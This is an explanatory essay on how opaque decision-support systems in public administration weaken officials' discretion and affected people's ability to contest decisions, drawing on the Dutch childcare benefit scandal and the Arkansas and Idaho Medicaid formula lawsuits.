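# How opaque decision-support systems in public administration weaken the agency of officials and affected people

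## What does it mean to lose agency to a decision-support system?

A decision-support system in public administration is software that scores, sorts, summarises or recommends in a case that a human official formally decides. Agencies use these systems for benefits, home care, job programmes and visas, mostly to get through large caseloads and to treat like cases alike. Some use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data, but many are formulas that people wrote by hand. Critics object that when nobody can trace how the software produces its output, the official's approval means little and the applicant has nobody with whom to dispute the decision. Such disputes have reached courts in Arkansas, Idaho, Poland and Canada, and governments are still adding systems. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reported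 that Australia planned to determine disability funding with an algorithm that nobody had yet validated.

A Dutch case shows what the critics mean. From 2013 an algorithm gave every recipient of childcare benefit a risk score between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the claim was wrong or fraudulent. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), a civil servant had to review each flagged file by hand but got no information about why the score was high. Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families* describes the case of Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband, whom the tax office asked in 2014 to prove that they had spent the benefit on childcare. They sent the papers, and the office asked for more without saying which. Then the payments stopped, and the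 couple were told to repay €7,000 for one year and €9,000 for another. According to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, parents in this position could not find out what mistake they had made because the official handling the file did not know either.

### Whose agency?

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under statutory or Crown powers and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include refusing a visa and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. The directive also covers systems that leave the final decision to a human. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* classifies a decision as partly automated as soon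 as software presents the officer with a score, a summary or a recommendation, even if the software only applies a fixed set of rules.

The officials are public employees who decide or prepare cases, such as nurse assessors, job-centre clerks and visa officers. Their discretion is the room that law and procedure leave them to judge a case on its facts. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) quotes an older definition by the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis: a public officer's freedom to choose among courses of action and inaction within the effective limits of the officer's authority. The word "effective" matters because an official may have the legal right to disagree with a score but no time to do it.

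For an official, agency means being able to reach a judgment and answer for it. For an affected person, such as an applicant or beneficiary, it means being able to understand, influence and contest a decision. In the Dutch case both groups lost agency, but one can lose it without the other. If a legislature replaces a clerk's opinion about who deserves a grant with a published income table, the clerk has nothing left to decide, but the applicant can look up the right amount and complain if the letter shows a different one. If an official understands a risk score and feels free to ignore it, but the department never tells the applicant that the score exists, the official can still exercise judgment while the applicant has no way to contest the score.

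Child welfare caseworkers seem to have kept a good deal of their agency as officials. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores, paid attention to extreme ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. These findings leave open whether the families could see or dispute the scores.

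Officials' agency was already limited before decision-support systems. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes public employment as a trade in which officials give up some freedom to act on their own convictions and in return carry little personal blame for decisions that follow the rules. A decision-support system can undermine that trade. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) points out that officials usually remain responsible after the software is introduced, although they had no say in adopting it. Managers expect them to work faster while checking suggestions they may only partly understand.

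### From the street to the software designers

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the standard account of why officials' discretion matters. Lipsky argues that the decisions of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face add up to the policy that people actually get. Detailed rules do not prevent this. Welfare regulations, for example, were so voluminous and changed so often that workers could only apply them selectively.

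Lipsky describes US Veterans Administration hospitals that could not treat outpatients, except for services such as blood tests before an expected admission. Doctors apparently used this exception to treat patients who they thought needed care but not a bed, since few of the patients treated under it were ever admitted. When the administration began to allow outpatient care openly, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the new programme.

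Lipsky thought it difficult, if not impossible, to reduce this discretion severely, because many situations are too complicated for written instructions and the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. He also thought that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker.

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued that officials in one kind of agency had largely lost their discretion. Their main example is the Dutch student grants office. Its officers once knew many of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. The office introduced computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officers could do little except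 accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 statute then set out the assessment in such detail that form processors replaced the officers. By the late 1990s students were increasingly entering their own data, and the form processors' jobs were disappearing too.

Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three stages of bureaucracy, which they call street-level, screen-level and system-level. Officials still have some part in individual cases at screen level, but at system level they are involved only if the citizen objects. Decision-support systems therefore belong to the screen-level stage.

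Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn a statute into decision trees. To do this, they must decide what the statute's vague terms mean. Bovens and Zouridis saw this work as closer to drafting rules than to applying them, and asked who checks the people doing it.

They limited the claim to what they called "decision-making factories", large agencies that handle thousands of cases within a legal framework, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Home care is hard to place in either group, because a nurse's assessment helps determine a legal entitlement. Later scholars have disagreed about whether software curtails officials' discretion or gives them better information for exercising it. Goldsmith and Yang think that both happen, depending on the task, and that AI redistributes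 discretion between the levels of an agency. Their paper is mostly conceptual, so it makes redistribution plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

### Five ways to move a decision

A system's influence is the difference between the decision an official makes with it and the one they would have made without it. That influence depends largely on where the software enters the process.

Officials lose agency most directly when a system's output is binding. After 1986, Dutch form processors typed in students' answers, and the computer calculated the grant and printed the decision. Nurses in Arkansas were in much the same position when a formula set home-care hours. Officials in such a position can no longer act on circumstances the designers did not provide for. Dutch prosecutors, for example, could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver established that a traffic sign had been missing.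 Bovens and Zouridis write that after fines were automated, the law no longer allowed this and the collection agency had no means of doing it.

In other systems, the output is a default that officials can depart from only by taking an extra step, such as writing a justification or getting a supervisor's signature. A recorded departure is called an override. Polish job-centre clerks could override a points score for unemployed people. Dutch grants officers in the early 1980s could also override the computer's proposal and were formally responsible for every assessment, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept it. Even when departing from an output takes no extra effort, people sometimes follow a wrong one against the evidence in front of them, a tendency known as automation bias.

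In triage, software sorts cases into groups that different officials or procedures then handle. This can change the outcome of a case even if the software makes no recommendation on its merits. The Dutch risk score sent some families to a review, while a family with a low score could have made the same mistake on the form and never heard about it. The Government of Canada's guide treats sorting by complexity as part of the decision when a machine defines the criteria, but not sorting by age or province under a rule in legislation.

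A summary affects what the official sees. If it leaves out or garbles a fact, the official may not know that there was anything to weigh, and the file contains no score for anyone to challenge. Powell (2026) recounts that in February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, on the ground that her job duties did not match. The duties attributed to her included wiring control circuits and building robot panels. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes the Toronto Star on the department's disclaimer that generative AI had supported the processing, an officer had verified the content, and the AI had neither made nor recommended the decision. Her lawyer believes that the software invented the job description. If so, the description could have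 settled the case even if the disclaimer is accurate about who decided.

Before a system handles any case, someone has to decide what a legal term means in the program, and that meaning then applies to everybody. The designers of the Dutch student finance system coded the rules on travel expenses according to an interpretation that an administrative court later rejected. This is a problem for the Canadian guide, which excludes systems that only automate calculations or implement straightforward legal criteria. Travel expenses presumably looked like a calculation too. Before the exemption can apply, someone has to judge whether a rule is straightforward enough to code without further judgment.

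### Why a simple formula can be opaque

A system is opaque when the people who use it, or are subject to it, cannot find out how it reaches its output. An agency or vendor may keep the rules secret. The system may be so complex that even someone with the full code cannot give a usable account of why a particular input led to a particular result. Or the rules may be available, but the official or applicant may lack the skill or training to understand them.

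These problems call for different remedies, and the 2023 text of the Canadian directive addresses them separately. It requires departments to keep a right of access to proprietary software for audits and court proceedings, and to release government-owned source code, with exceptions. It also requires a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made. Training requirements increase with the system's impact. The lowest level requires none, the second requires documentation, the third requires courses, and the highest requires recurring courses with proof of completion.

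Complexity is the only source of opacity that has much to do with machine learning. Suppose a home-care form has eight questions, with each answer worth 0 to 5 points. A total below 14 brings no help, 14 to 22 brings ten hours a week, and anything higher brings twenty. Anyone can do this arithmetic, but the agency keeps the point values and thresholds secret and shows the nurse only the answers and the resulting hours. A woman whose care drops from twenty hours to ten cannot tell whether the nurse recorded an answer differently, the agency changed a threshold, or a programmer mistyped a value, and the nurse cannot tell her. A nurse who handles hundreds of cases might work out some of the values by comparing them, but the woman has only her own case to go on.

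Publishing the table would end the secrecy, though it might not help a nurse who has never been trained in it or an applicant who cannot follow it. Adensamer and colleagues treat the ability to understand and question a system's output as a precondition for holding anyone responsible for using it. Publication would also not explain why the cutoff is 14 rather than 12, but people need to know the cutoff before they can ask how it is justified.

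### The case for less discretion

Bovens and Zouridis saw faults in the old grants office, which treated a grant as a favour more than a right. Officials decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. They remark that an expert system "will not look out the window". They also cite research on comparable agencies, where the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them.

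Lipsky defended the need for human judgment but also criticised how officials exercise it. Under heavy caseloads they ration services, stereotype and play favourites, and some of their decisions are what Lipsky calls "rubberstamping", even without a computer. The fair comparison for a decision-support system is therefore with the officials an agency actually employs, working at their actual caseloads, rather than with an attentive official who has ample time. Affected people may also gain agency when discretion shrinks, because they may then have a rule to point to, as a student under the 1986 statute did and the girl who could sew did not.

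This is a good argument against assuming that any loss of discretion is a harm. It is weaker as a defence of particular systems, because software can be unfair too, and on a larger scale. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish "retail bias", the prejudice of one official with one caseload, from "wholesale bias", which affects everyone whose case passes through the same system and is easier to deny because the system appears objective. Amnesty International found that the Dutch childcare algorithm flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones.

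Schmitz and Bryson reply that none of this is inherent in the technology. When responsibility is lost, they argue, it is because someone designed the software or the institution in a way that allowed it, and a well-designed system can make a public agency more transparent. One of their conditions is that the people who work with a system must be able to verify that it is functioning correctly. The Dutch civil servants could not do this because they were given a score without the reasons for it.

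## How did a formula replace nurses' judgment in Arkansas?

ARChoices is an Arkansas programme for people who are disabled or frail enough to qualify for a nursing home. It pays aides to help them get out of bed, wash, dress and eat at home. Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, funds the programme under a federal "waiver", which lifts some of Medicaid's usual requirements so that a state can serve a particular group. The state estimated that the average participant costs about $18,000 a year, compared with about $50,000 for someone in a nursing home or other institution, according to *ARChoices*, a 2017 guide from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that sued the state over the programme.

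Before 2013, a state nurse visited each person, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help they would get each week. In practice this could reach 48 hours in the programme for older people and 56 in the one for younger disabled adults. In 2013 the state introduced ArPath, a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but the nurse still set the hours. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services merged the two programmes into ARChoices and began to calculate hours with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups instead.

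### From questionnaire to hours

The nurse still visited and asked the questions, scoring each person on everyday tasks such as eating or using the toilet from 0 (manages alone) to 6 (totally dependent). Other answers covered diagnoses, treatments such as dialysis, and recent problems such as fever or weight loss. Software from an outside vendor then ran the answers through 16 pages of rules and put the person in one of 23 groups. Only about 60 of the answers affected the result. Each group had a fixed number of hours of care a week.

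Brant Fries, a health researcher at the University of Michigan, invented the sorting rules, but the department chose the hours for each group. According to Legal Aid, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers. So even someone who agreed with their group assignment could not find out why it came with 35 hours and not 40.

Davis reported in *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018) that most people could get fewer than 40 hours. The exceptions met special criteria, such as needing a breathing machine or intravenous feeding. By Legal Aid's count in November 2016, one person had qualified for the maximum of 81 hours and 158 people for 46, while everyone else assessed so far got 37 or fewer. Anyone in this last group who had received 56 hours under the old programme therefore lost at least 19 of them.

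Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, has served as an alderman in the small town of Cash. The programme paid his parents to care for him. Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020) report in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* that his hours of care fell from 56 to 32 although his condition had not changed. The family reluctantly began to consider a nursing home, which by the state's own averages would have cost far more than keeping him at home.

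### What Ethel Jacobs's nurse could change

Ethel Jacobs of West Helena was 90, had advanced dementia, could not leave her bed and used a feeding tube. Aides looked after her while her son was at work. Under the formula, her hours of care fell from 46 a week to 35, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*.

The nurse who assessed Jacobs could still affect the result through the scores. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the case, found that for some people, a 3 instead of a 4 on a single item meant dozens fewer hours a month. But nurses did not know how the formula worked, so they could not tell which scores mattered, and they could not override the result. Jacobs's nurse could not add hours even if the nurse thought 35 would not cover the son's working week. Tammy Dobbs, another woman with cerebral palsy, protested when her assessor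 announced a cut. The assessor replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me," according to a 2021 Guardian article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

People could appeal, and Legal Aid of Arkansas advised them to check the 18-page assessment report for answers that the nurse had recorded wrongly. That would not have helped Jacobs, because the error in her case was in the software. When Fries, the formula's inventor, worked through her case during the trial, he found that the software had put her in a less severe group than his rules called for. The error came to light because a lawyer could question him on the witness stand, an opportunity that ordinary appeals do not provide. De Liban said that at one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won.

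The software turned out to have two problems. The vendor had used a version of the rules that left out diabetes, and Fries later reported to the state that this had disadvantaged about 19 per cent of beneficiaries. He considered the choice between the two versions marginal and would not call it an error. The second problem was plainly a mistake. The vendor had miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong result, mostly too few hours.

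Craig Cloud, who directed the state's Division of Aging and Adult Services, and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. This summary of the testimony comes from Legal Aid, the opposing side, but it is consistent with the department running the software for months without noticing either problem. Cloud had also filled in the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Financial Impact Statement* for the rules that created ARChoices. In it, he justified the merger as a way to run the services more efficiently and make them more consistent, and projected higher spending, mainly because of a rise in the hourly rate for personal care.

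The formula was a fixed set of rules, not machine learning, and Fries could apply it to a single case himself. He thought a formula could serve people well even if most of them could not understand it. But he also said he had advised the state to phase in the changes and leave people some room to adjust the results, and that officials had not listened. If so, the state chose to take the decision away from nurses, though the formula did not require it.

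### How many people lost hours

The figures for the cuts measure different things. The most common one, that 47 per cent lost hours, comes from a department review in May 2016. Legal Aid applied it to everyone in the programme, or about 4,000 people losing hours. Davis, also citing Legal Aid, described it as the share of recipients assessed by then, and added that 43 per cent had gained hours and 10 per cent had seen no change. The state reassesses people once a year and had used the formula for only five months, so it had probably not reassessed everyone yet, and the number who had lost hours by then was probably well below 4,000.

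The average cut alleged by the people who later sued in state court was also 43 per cent, according to the case summary in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They were a handful of people with profound physical disabilities who had gone to a lawyer because of their cuts, so this figure is a poor guide to the average participant's cut. About 100 people came to Legal Aid in the first year or so. Most of them had been getting 40 hours or more and had lost between 20 and 60 per cent.

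De Liban told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette in 2018 that the formula had cut most recipients' care from about eight hours a day to about five. That is hard to reconcile with 43 per cent gaining hours. Eight hours a day was the old maximum for younger adults, so his description probably fits them better than the programme as a whole.

The department defended the formula as an objective tool and argued that the old method had left room for favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Beneficiaries answered that the state had no evidence of such bias. Some people's hours increased under the formula, which could support the department's case, because they may have been getting too little under the nurses. But according to Legal Aid, the department never released data on how large the cuts and increases were or who got them. Without that data, nobody outside the department could tell whether the formula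 had moved hours towards the people who needed them most. The cases of Legal Aid's own clients suggest that it moved hours away from those people, but these clients are not a random sample.

### The federal case: explain the cut

Legal Aid sued in federal court in May 2016 on behalf of Ledgerwood and Jacobs. The docket, in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), shows that Judge D. P. Marshall dismissed Ledgerwood's claims in July because his circumstances at the time did not give him standing. Marshall ordered the department not to reduce Jacobs's benefits before a final decision, but declined to stop it from using ArPath or running ARChoices in general.

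After a three-day trial, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled partly for each side in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). Jacobs won her claim about notice because the department had not properly told her why her hours were falling. The court rejected her claim that the department must decide by "ascertainable standards", meaning standards that people can find out. Of her claims, this one came closest to challenging the formula itself. Marshall gave the reasons aloud in court and the written judgment does not repeat them, so it does not show what the court thought of the formula's merits.

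The accompanying order required notices to explain in plain terms why benefits were being reduced, refer specifically to the method, and be as specific as practicable about the person's health conditions, as the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit later recounted in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). The order covered only Jacobs, but the department promised in court to fix its notices for everyone. This helped affected people, because someone who knows which score changed can dispute it, but the nurses still had no say over the hours.

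### The state case: adopt the rule properly

In January 2017 seven beneficiaries sued in state court, arguing that the department had not given the public enough detail about the formula when it adopted the rule. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven and reducing their hours under the formula. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order in November 2017, finding that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm and were likely to win.

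Griffen's ruling on 14 May 2018 went further, barring the department from using the formula for anyone in Arkansas until it had properly adopted a rule. Griffen found that the department's public notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change in method. The department could still bring back the same formula by following the right procedure. De Liban's later statement in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account of the campaign against the cuts, that a court had thrown the algorithm out is therefore true only in a limited sense.

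Within days, the department proposed an emergency rule, which needs no public notice, and a committee of state legislators approved it the same week. Judge Griffen suspended the rule on 21 May and two days later held the department in contempt of court, calling the rule "deliberate and calculated disobedience".

### The halt, and the email about discretion

The department said it now had no lawful way to assess anyone. By 11 June 2018, it had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 participants due for their annual assessment, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Legal Aid replied that the department could let nurses set the hours again, as they had before 2016.

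State officials put this to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that approves waivers. George Failla, a deputy director there, replied by email that Arkansas had to use an assessment method consistent with the one in its waiver. He wrote that the agency had approved no alternative and "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", so the state could not let nurses allocate hours at their discretion. De Liban replied that Failla was answering a "very short and slanted" letter from the state and might not know all the facts. De Liban also said that federal regulations did not require an algorithm, and that before 2016 the department had used an electronic questionnaire while nurses still set the hours.

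Both sides could be right about the rules. Federal regulations may let states choose a method, while this waiver tied Arkansas to the tool named in it. The department says the federal agency approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. But Failla also ruled out professional discretion in general, which is hard to reconcile with the years when nurses set hours in federally funded programmes. Either the agency had changed what it would accept, or Failla was answering a narrower question than the email suggests.

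In the meantime the department followed the ordinary procedure, taking public comments and holding five hearings around the state. Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October 2018. By then almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 participants were overdue for an assessment, according to a later Arkansas Democrat-Gazette report. The litigation had protected people who stood to lose hours, but the stalemate had left new applicants waiting for care.

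In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. The majority held that the department had complied with Griffen's order by adopting the emergency rule. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, pointing out that the department had not shown that it asked the federal agency about other methods before declaring an emergency. Failla's email did not help the department here, because it arrived about four weeks after the rule.

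The federal court required the department to explain each cut, and the state courts considered how the department had adopted the rule and whether it had obeyed an order. None of these rulings settled whether a state may replace a nurse's judgment with a formula.

### After the formula

Legislators approved a different method in December 2018, and the department had stopped using the formula by January, before the April 2019 decision. The new tool, the Arkansas Independent Assessment (ARIA), also relies on an algorithm, which sorts people into tiers that indicate whether they are eligible. A nurse from a private company, Optum, visits and asks the assessment questions. According to slides from AFMC (2019), an Arkansas health-care organisation, a state office then makes the final decision on eligibility, and a state nurse visits to draw up a service plan within a spending limit. Nurses thus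 regained some role in allocating care, but only for people already found eligible.

According to De Liban's account of the later years, also titled *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the new system found 30 per cent of participants ineligible. For some, the cuts took effect before they could appeal. Ginger Elder lost all her services. Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia, went from 33 hours a week to 24, even though she had appealed in time and asked to keep her hours until the hearing. According to her lawsuit, which the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported on in 2020, she skipped about one meal a day and lay in soiled clothing for hours longer than before. The lawsuit also alleged that for more than a year and a half the department had nobody assigned to check whether appeals had arrived in time for benefits to continue.

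The department conceded that it had wrongly cut off benefits during the appeals of Elder, Dearmore and a third plaintiff, Benjamin Taylor, but called this a mistake. It asked for the case to be dismissed, and the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit refused in December 2022. The parties settled in 2023, before any court had decided whether officials had violated the plaintiffs' rights. The department agreed to pay $120,000 to each plaintiff and $100,000 for legal fees and costs, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*. It also agreed to change its notices, allow 35 days instead of 30 for an appeal, and continue benefits automatically during a timely appeal unless the person opts out.

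ARChoices still uses ARIA. In November 2025 the state proposed adding the programme's tier rules to the assessment manual (Hill, 2025, *Updates to the Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals*). People in Tiers 0 and 1 do not need enough help to qualify. A score of 3 for physical help with eating, for instance, is enough for Tier 2, the tier that fits ARChoices. But a score of 2 or more for medical treatments and monitoring puts a person in Tier 3, and people who need skilled nursing care are also ineligible. This explains why, among the roughly 30 people who contacted Legal Aid in early 2019 after losing their place in the programme, the state had found some not disabled enough and others too disabled.

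In its *Notice of Rule Making* of June 2026, the Arkansas Department of Human Services published a revised proposal that it plans to put into effect on 1 September. The department describes the ARChoices assessment procedures in the proposal as already in use but new to the manual. It is also planning a broader redesign of the programme. Hill and Inman (2025), in *Updates from Aging & Adult Services*, acknowledge that the budgets for home services are well below what the state spends on people in institutions, which makes it harder for participants to stay at home.

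## Why could disabled people in Idaho not contest their budgets?

Idaho's formula calculated an annual budget rather than weekly hours of care. The state used it in a Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities, such as autism or Down's syndrome, who qualify for long-term institutional care but live at home or elsewhere in the community. The programme had about 3,600 participants in 2016, when a federal judge ruled the formula unconstitutional. The Arkansas courts never decided whether that state's formula was constitutional.

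### From an assessment to a budget

Judge B. Lynn Winmill described the assessment procedure in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). A contractor's assessor visited the participant, usually with a guardian or relative present, filled in a six-page form about the person's needs, and then typed the answers into a computer. For using the toilet, the choices were "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support", and each had its own dollar amount, which assessors had no say in setting.

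The calculation was a weighted sum that started from a fixed amount, called the constant, and added or subtracted money for each answer. One plaintiff, K.C., started at $24,476.75 for 2011–12. Her age took off $3,190.68 and her living situation added $8,881.87. Those two adjustments alone would have given her $30,167.94, but other answers also moved the total up or down.

The department built the formula from the records of past participants, using statistical software. In that respect it was closer to machine learning than Arkansas's hand-written rules were. But the result was a spreadsheet, and anyone who had it could redo the calculation for K.C.

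Some of the inputs came from a 20-page booklet called the Scales of Independent Behavior – Revised (SIB-R). The assessor scored how well the person did tasks such as copying a circle, and how often they hurt themselves or broke things. The assessor then copied the points by hand onto worksheets and added them up. Winmill noted that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

Participants next drew up a plan of services, which a care manager at the department approved or rejected. The care manager judged whether the plan met the participant's needs, but the plan also had to fit the budget. If the participant appealed the decision, a hearing officer could send the plan back for another review but could not change the budget either.

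### A lower figure without a reason

In July 2011, the department changed how much each answer was worth in the formula, which facts counted, and the amount the calculation started from, according to Midpage, a legal research service. Many participants' budgets fell, and the department's notices gave the new amount but no reason for the change. Some participants sued in January 2012, alleging that the state had cut their assistance by 42 per cent and "will not explain why", according to Courthouse News' *What's the Big Secret*.

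If K.C. opened such a notice and found that her budget had fallen by $5,000, she could not tell from the total alone how to contest the cut. A statement from her caregiver could prove a mistake in the assessment, such as "assistance" recorded where she needs "total support". But that statement would be useless if the department had lowered the constant in the formula, because she would then have to argue that the new constant was wrong. In July 2011 she might well have looked for an error in her assessment, although the change was in the formula.

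At first the department would not release the formula and called its reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho. The ACLU represents the participants, so this is the opposing side's account. But the Associated Press (2016) also reported that officials retreated from an earlier claim and offered to show 12 residents the budget information if they promised to keep it secret. The residents refused. Accepting might have helped those 12 people check their own budgets, but they could not have shared what they learned with thousands of others who had the same problem.

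Trade secrecy was an odd defence for a tool that a state agency had built for its own use. The agency had a stronger reason to withhold the SIB-R booklet, because a commercial publisher owned the copyright.

### The injunctions of 2012 to 2015

The court stopped the reductions for the people who had sued and ordered the department to give them the documents behind their budgets. The department kept sending the same kind of notice to everyone else. Ritchie Eppink, then legal director of the ACLU of Idaho, said the department was trying "to wiggle out", and the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent everyone in the programme.

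The court agreed in March 2014. According to Midpage's summary of *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, the court extended the injunction to all participants and reversed improper reductions, restoring budgets either to their level before July 2011 or to their highest level since. It also ordered the department to disclose its budget tools to participants and to members of the public who made a records request.

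By this time the department was attaching the completed assessment form and the budget worksheet to its notices. The court still found the notices inadequate because recipients had to infer the reasons. K.C. could now see that her age had reduced her budget by $3,190.68. But to find out why her budget had fallen, she would have had to compare the worksheet with the previous year's, line by line.

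The department appealed, arguing that a lower budget took nothing away from anyone until the state refused a service, and that nobody could count on last year's amount because the state reassessed everyone annually. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both arguments, according to Midpage. Since a plan could not cost more than the budget, a lower budget in effect reduced the services. Idaho law gave participants a legitimate claim to those services, and the US Constitution protects such a claim as property.

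### What due process means

Due process is the constitutional requirement that the government follow a fair procedure before it takes away a person's life, liberty or property. At a minimum, the person must have a real chance to be heard while it can still affect the outcome. Courts decide what more the government must do using a test from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. A judge weighs what the person stands to lose against the burden a better procedure would place on the government. The judge also considers how likely the current procedure is to produce mistakes and how many of them a better one would prevent.

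This test allows a state to lower a budget. Winmill rejected the plaintiffs' argument that any cut made for budgetary reasons would unlawfully put them at risk of having to move into an institution. He objected to how Idaho calculated the reductions and how it handled people's complaints about them.

### The records behind the formula

The department began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in its systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that put a person's budget at $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them. Nobody there looked into why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the other 265 lacked crucial assessment data.

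Winmill wrote that 66 per cent of the original sample had gone unused. That figure is consistent with counting from the roughly 2,200 records left after the first round of removals. Of all 3,512 records, 79 per cent went unused.

The department replied that the final sample was still statistically significant. A sample of 733 can be large enough if the missing people resemble the ones who remain. But Derrick Snow, the department's analyst, found that the region around Caldwell had substantially fewer records than its size warranted, because of a change in how staff there kept the database. The gaps were therefore not random. Winmill also took the known errors as a sign of others that the department had not found.

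Jean Christensen, a programme manager, estimated that about 15 per cent of participants might need more than the formula gave them. Snow estimated up to 10 per cent. In a programme of 3,600 people, that is about 540 people by Christensen's estimate and up to 360 by Snow's. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget, but Winmill observed that this could be true even if hundreds of others had too little.

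The department had also offered a "reconsideration", in which a person reviewed the formula's figure. Reviewers raised 62 per cent of the budgets they examined. People who were content with their budget presumably did not ask for a review, so the formula's error rate across the whole programme was probably much lower. The department later abolished the procedure.

The department knew that it needed to recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. It had also never checked how many people were getting too little. Christensen testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly but had received legal advice to stop during the litigation.

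Winmill concluded that the formula was so unreliable that it "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". He did not explain at length what made it arbitrary, but the findings suggest that a person's budget could fall because of database gaps unrelated to the person's needs, and that the department had no routine check that would have caught this. He added that he was not asking for perfection. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the formula, so he told the department to work out a plan with the participants' lawyers to improve it and test it regularly.

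### An appeal that few could use

Appeals went first to one of two programme managers, who could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature, which had introduced this test in 2011, nor the department had defined it. Christensen relied on her own judgment, and people whose appeals failed at this stage were not told why. So an official had discretion over the budget, but participants could not see the basis for her decision or for the formula's result.

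Christensen said that the department did not expect participants to read the notices alone and relied on guardians and planning teams to help them. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no guardian or conservator. Winmill also counted 859 people, about a fifth of participants, who had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. Service coordinators could help them, but the department did not specifically pay for time spent on appeals. One coordinator, Penny Klossner, said that most of her clients could not read the notice and that the hearing alone usually took two to four hours. When a lawyer asked Christensen how the department made sure that people got to appeal if nobody volunteered to help them, she replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

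The department did not let participants who did get to a hearing use the SIB-R booklet as evidence. They could look at particular questions and answers but not copy them. The department's justification came from the publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, which feared substantial losses if people copied the booklet and argued that confidentiality prevented "teaching to the test". The second reason has some merit, since an assessment is less useful if people can rehearse for it.

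Winmill weighed these concerns under the *Mathews* test and decided against secrecy. An assessor might have added the points wrongly or misjudged what someone could do, and nobody could prove it without the booklet. He suggested releasing only the scoring pages and worksheets that a participant needed, under a protective court order.

He also rejected the department's latest draft of the budget notice. It let an assessor tick a box saying she had "verified" a change in the participant's abilities, without explaining how. If she had relied on someone else's remark, the participant could not have answered it.

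The faults in the formula and in the appeals needed separate repairs. K.C.'s budget would still have been built on 733 records even if it had been explained to her perfectly. Even a formula that was right for 99 people in 100 would have left one person who needed the reasons, the papers and somebody to help. Winmill linked the two problems by arguing that appeals that could correct budgets were especially important when the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little.

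An individual appeal would have been very unlikely to uncover the missing records. The participants' lawyers found them over several years of litigation, and in 2016 the court awarded the lawyers about $400,000 in fees for their work up to that point.

### The settlement and the second secret

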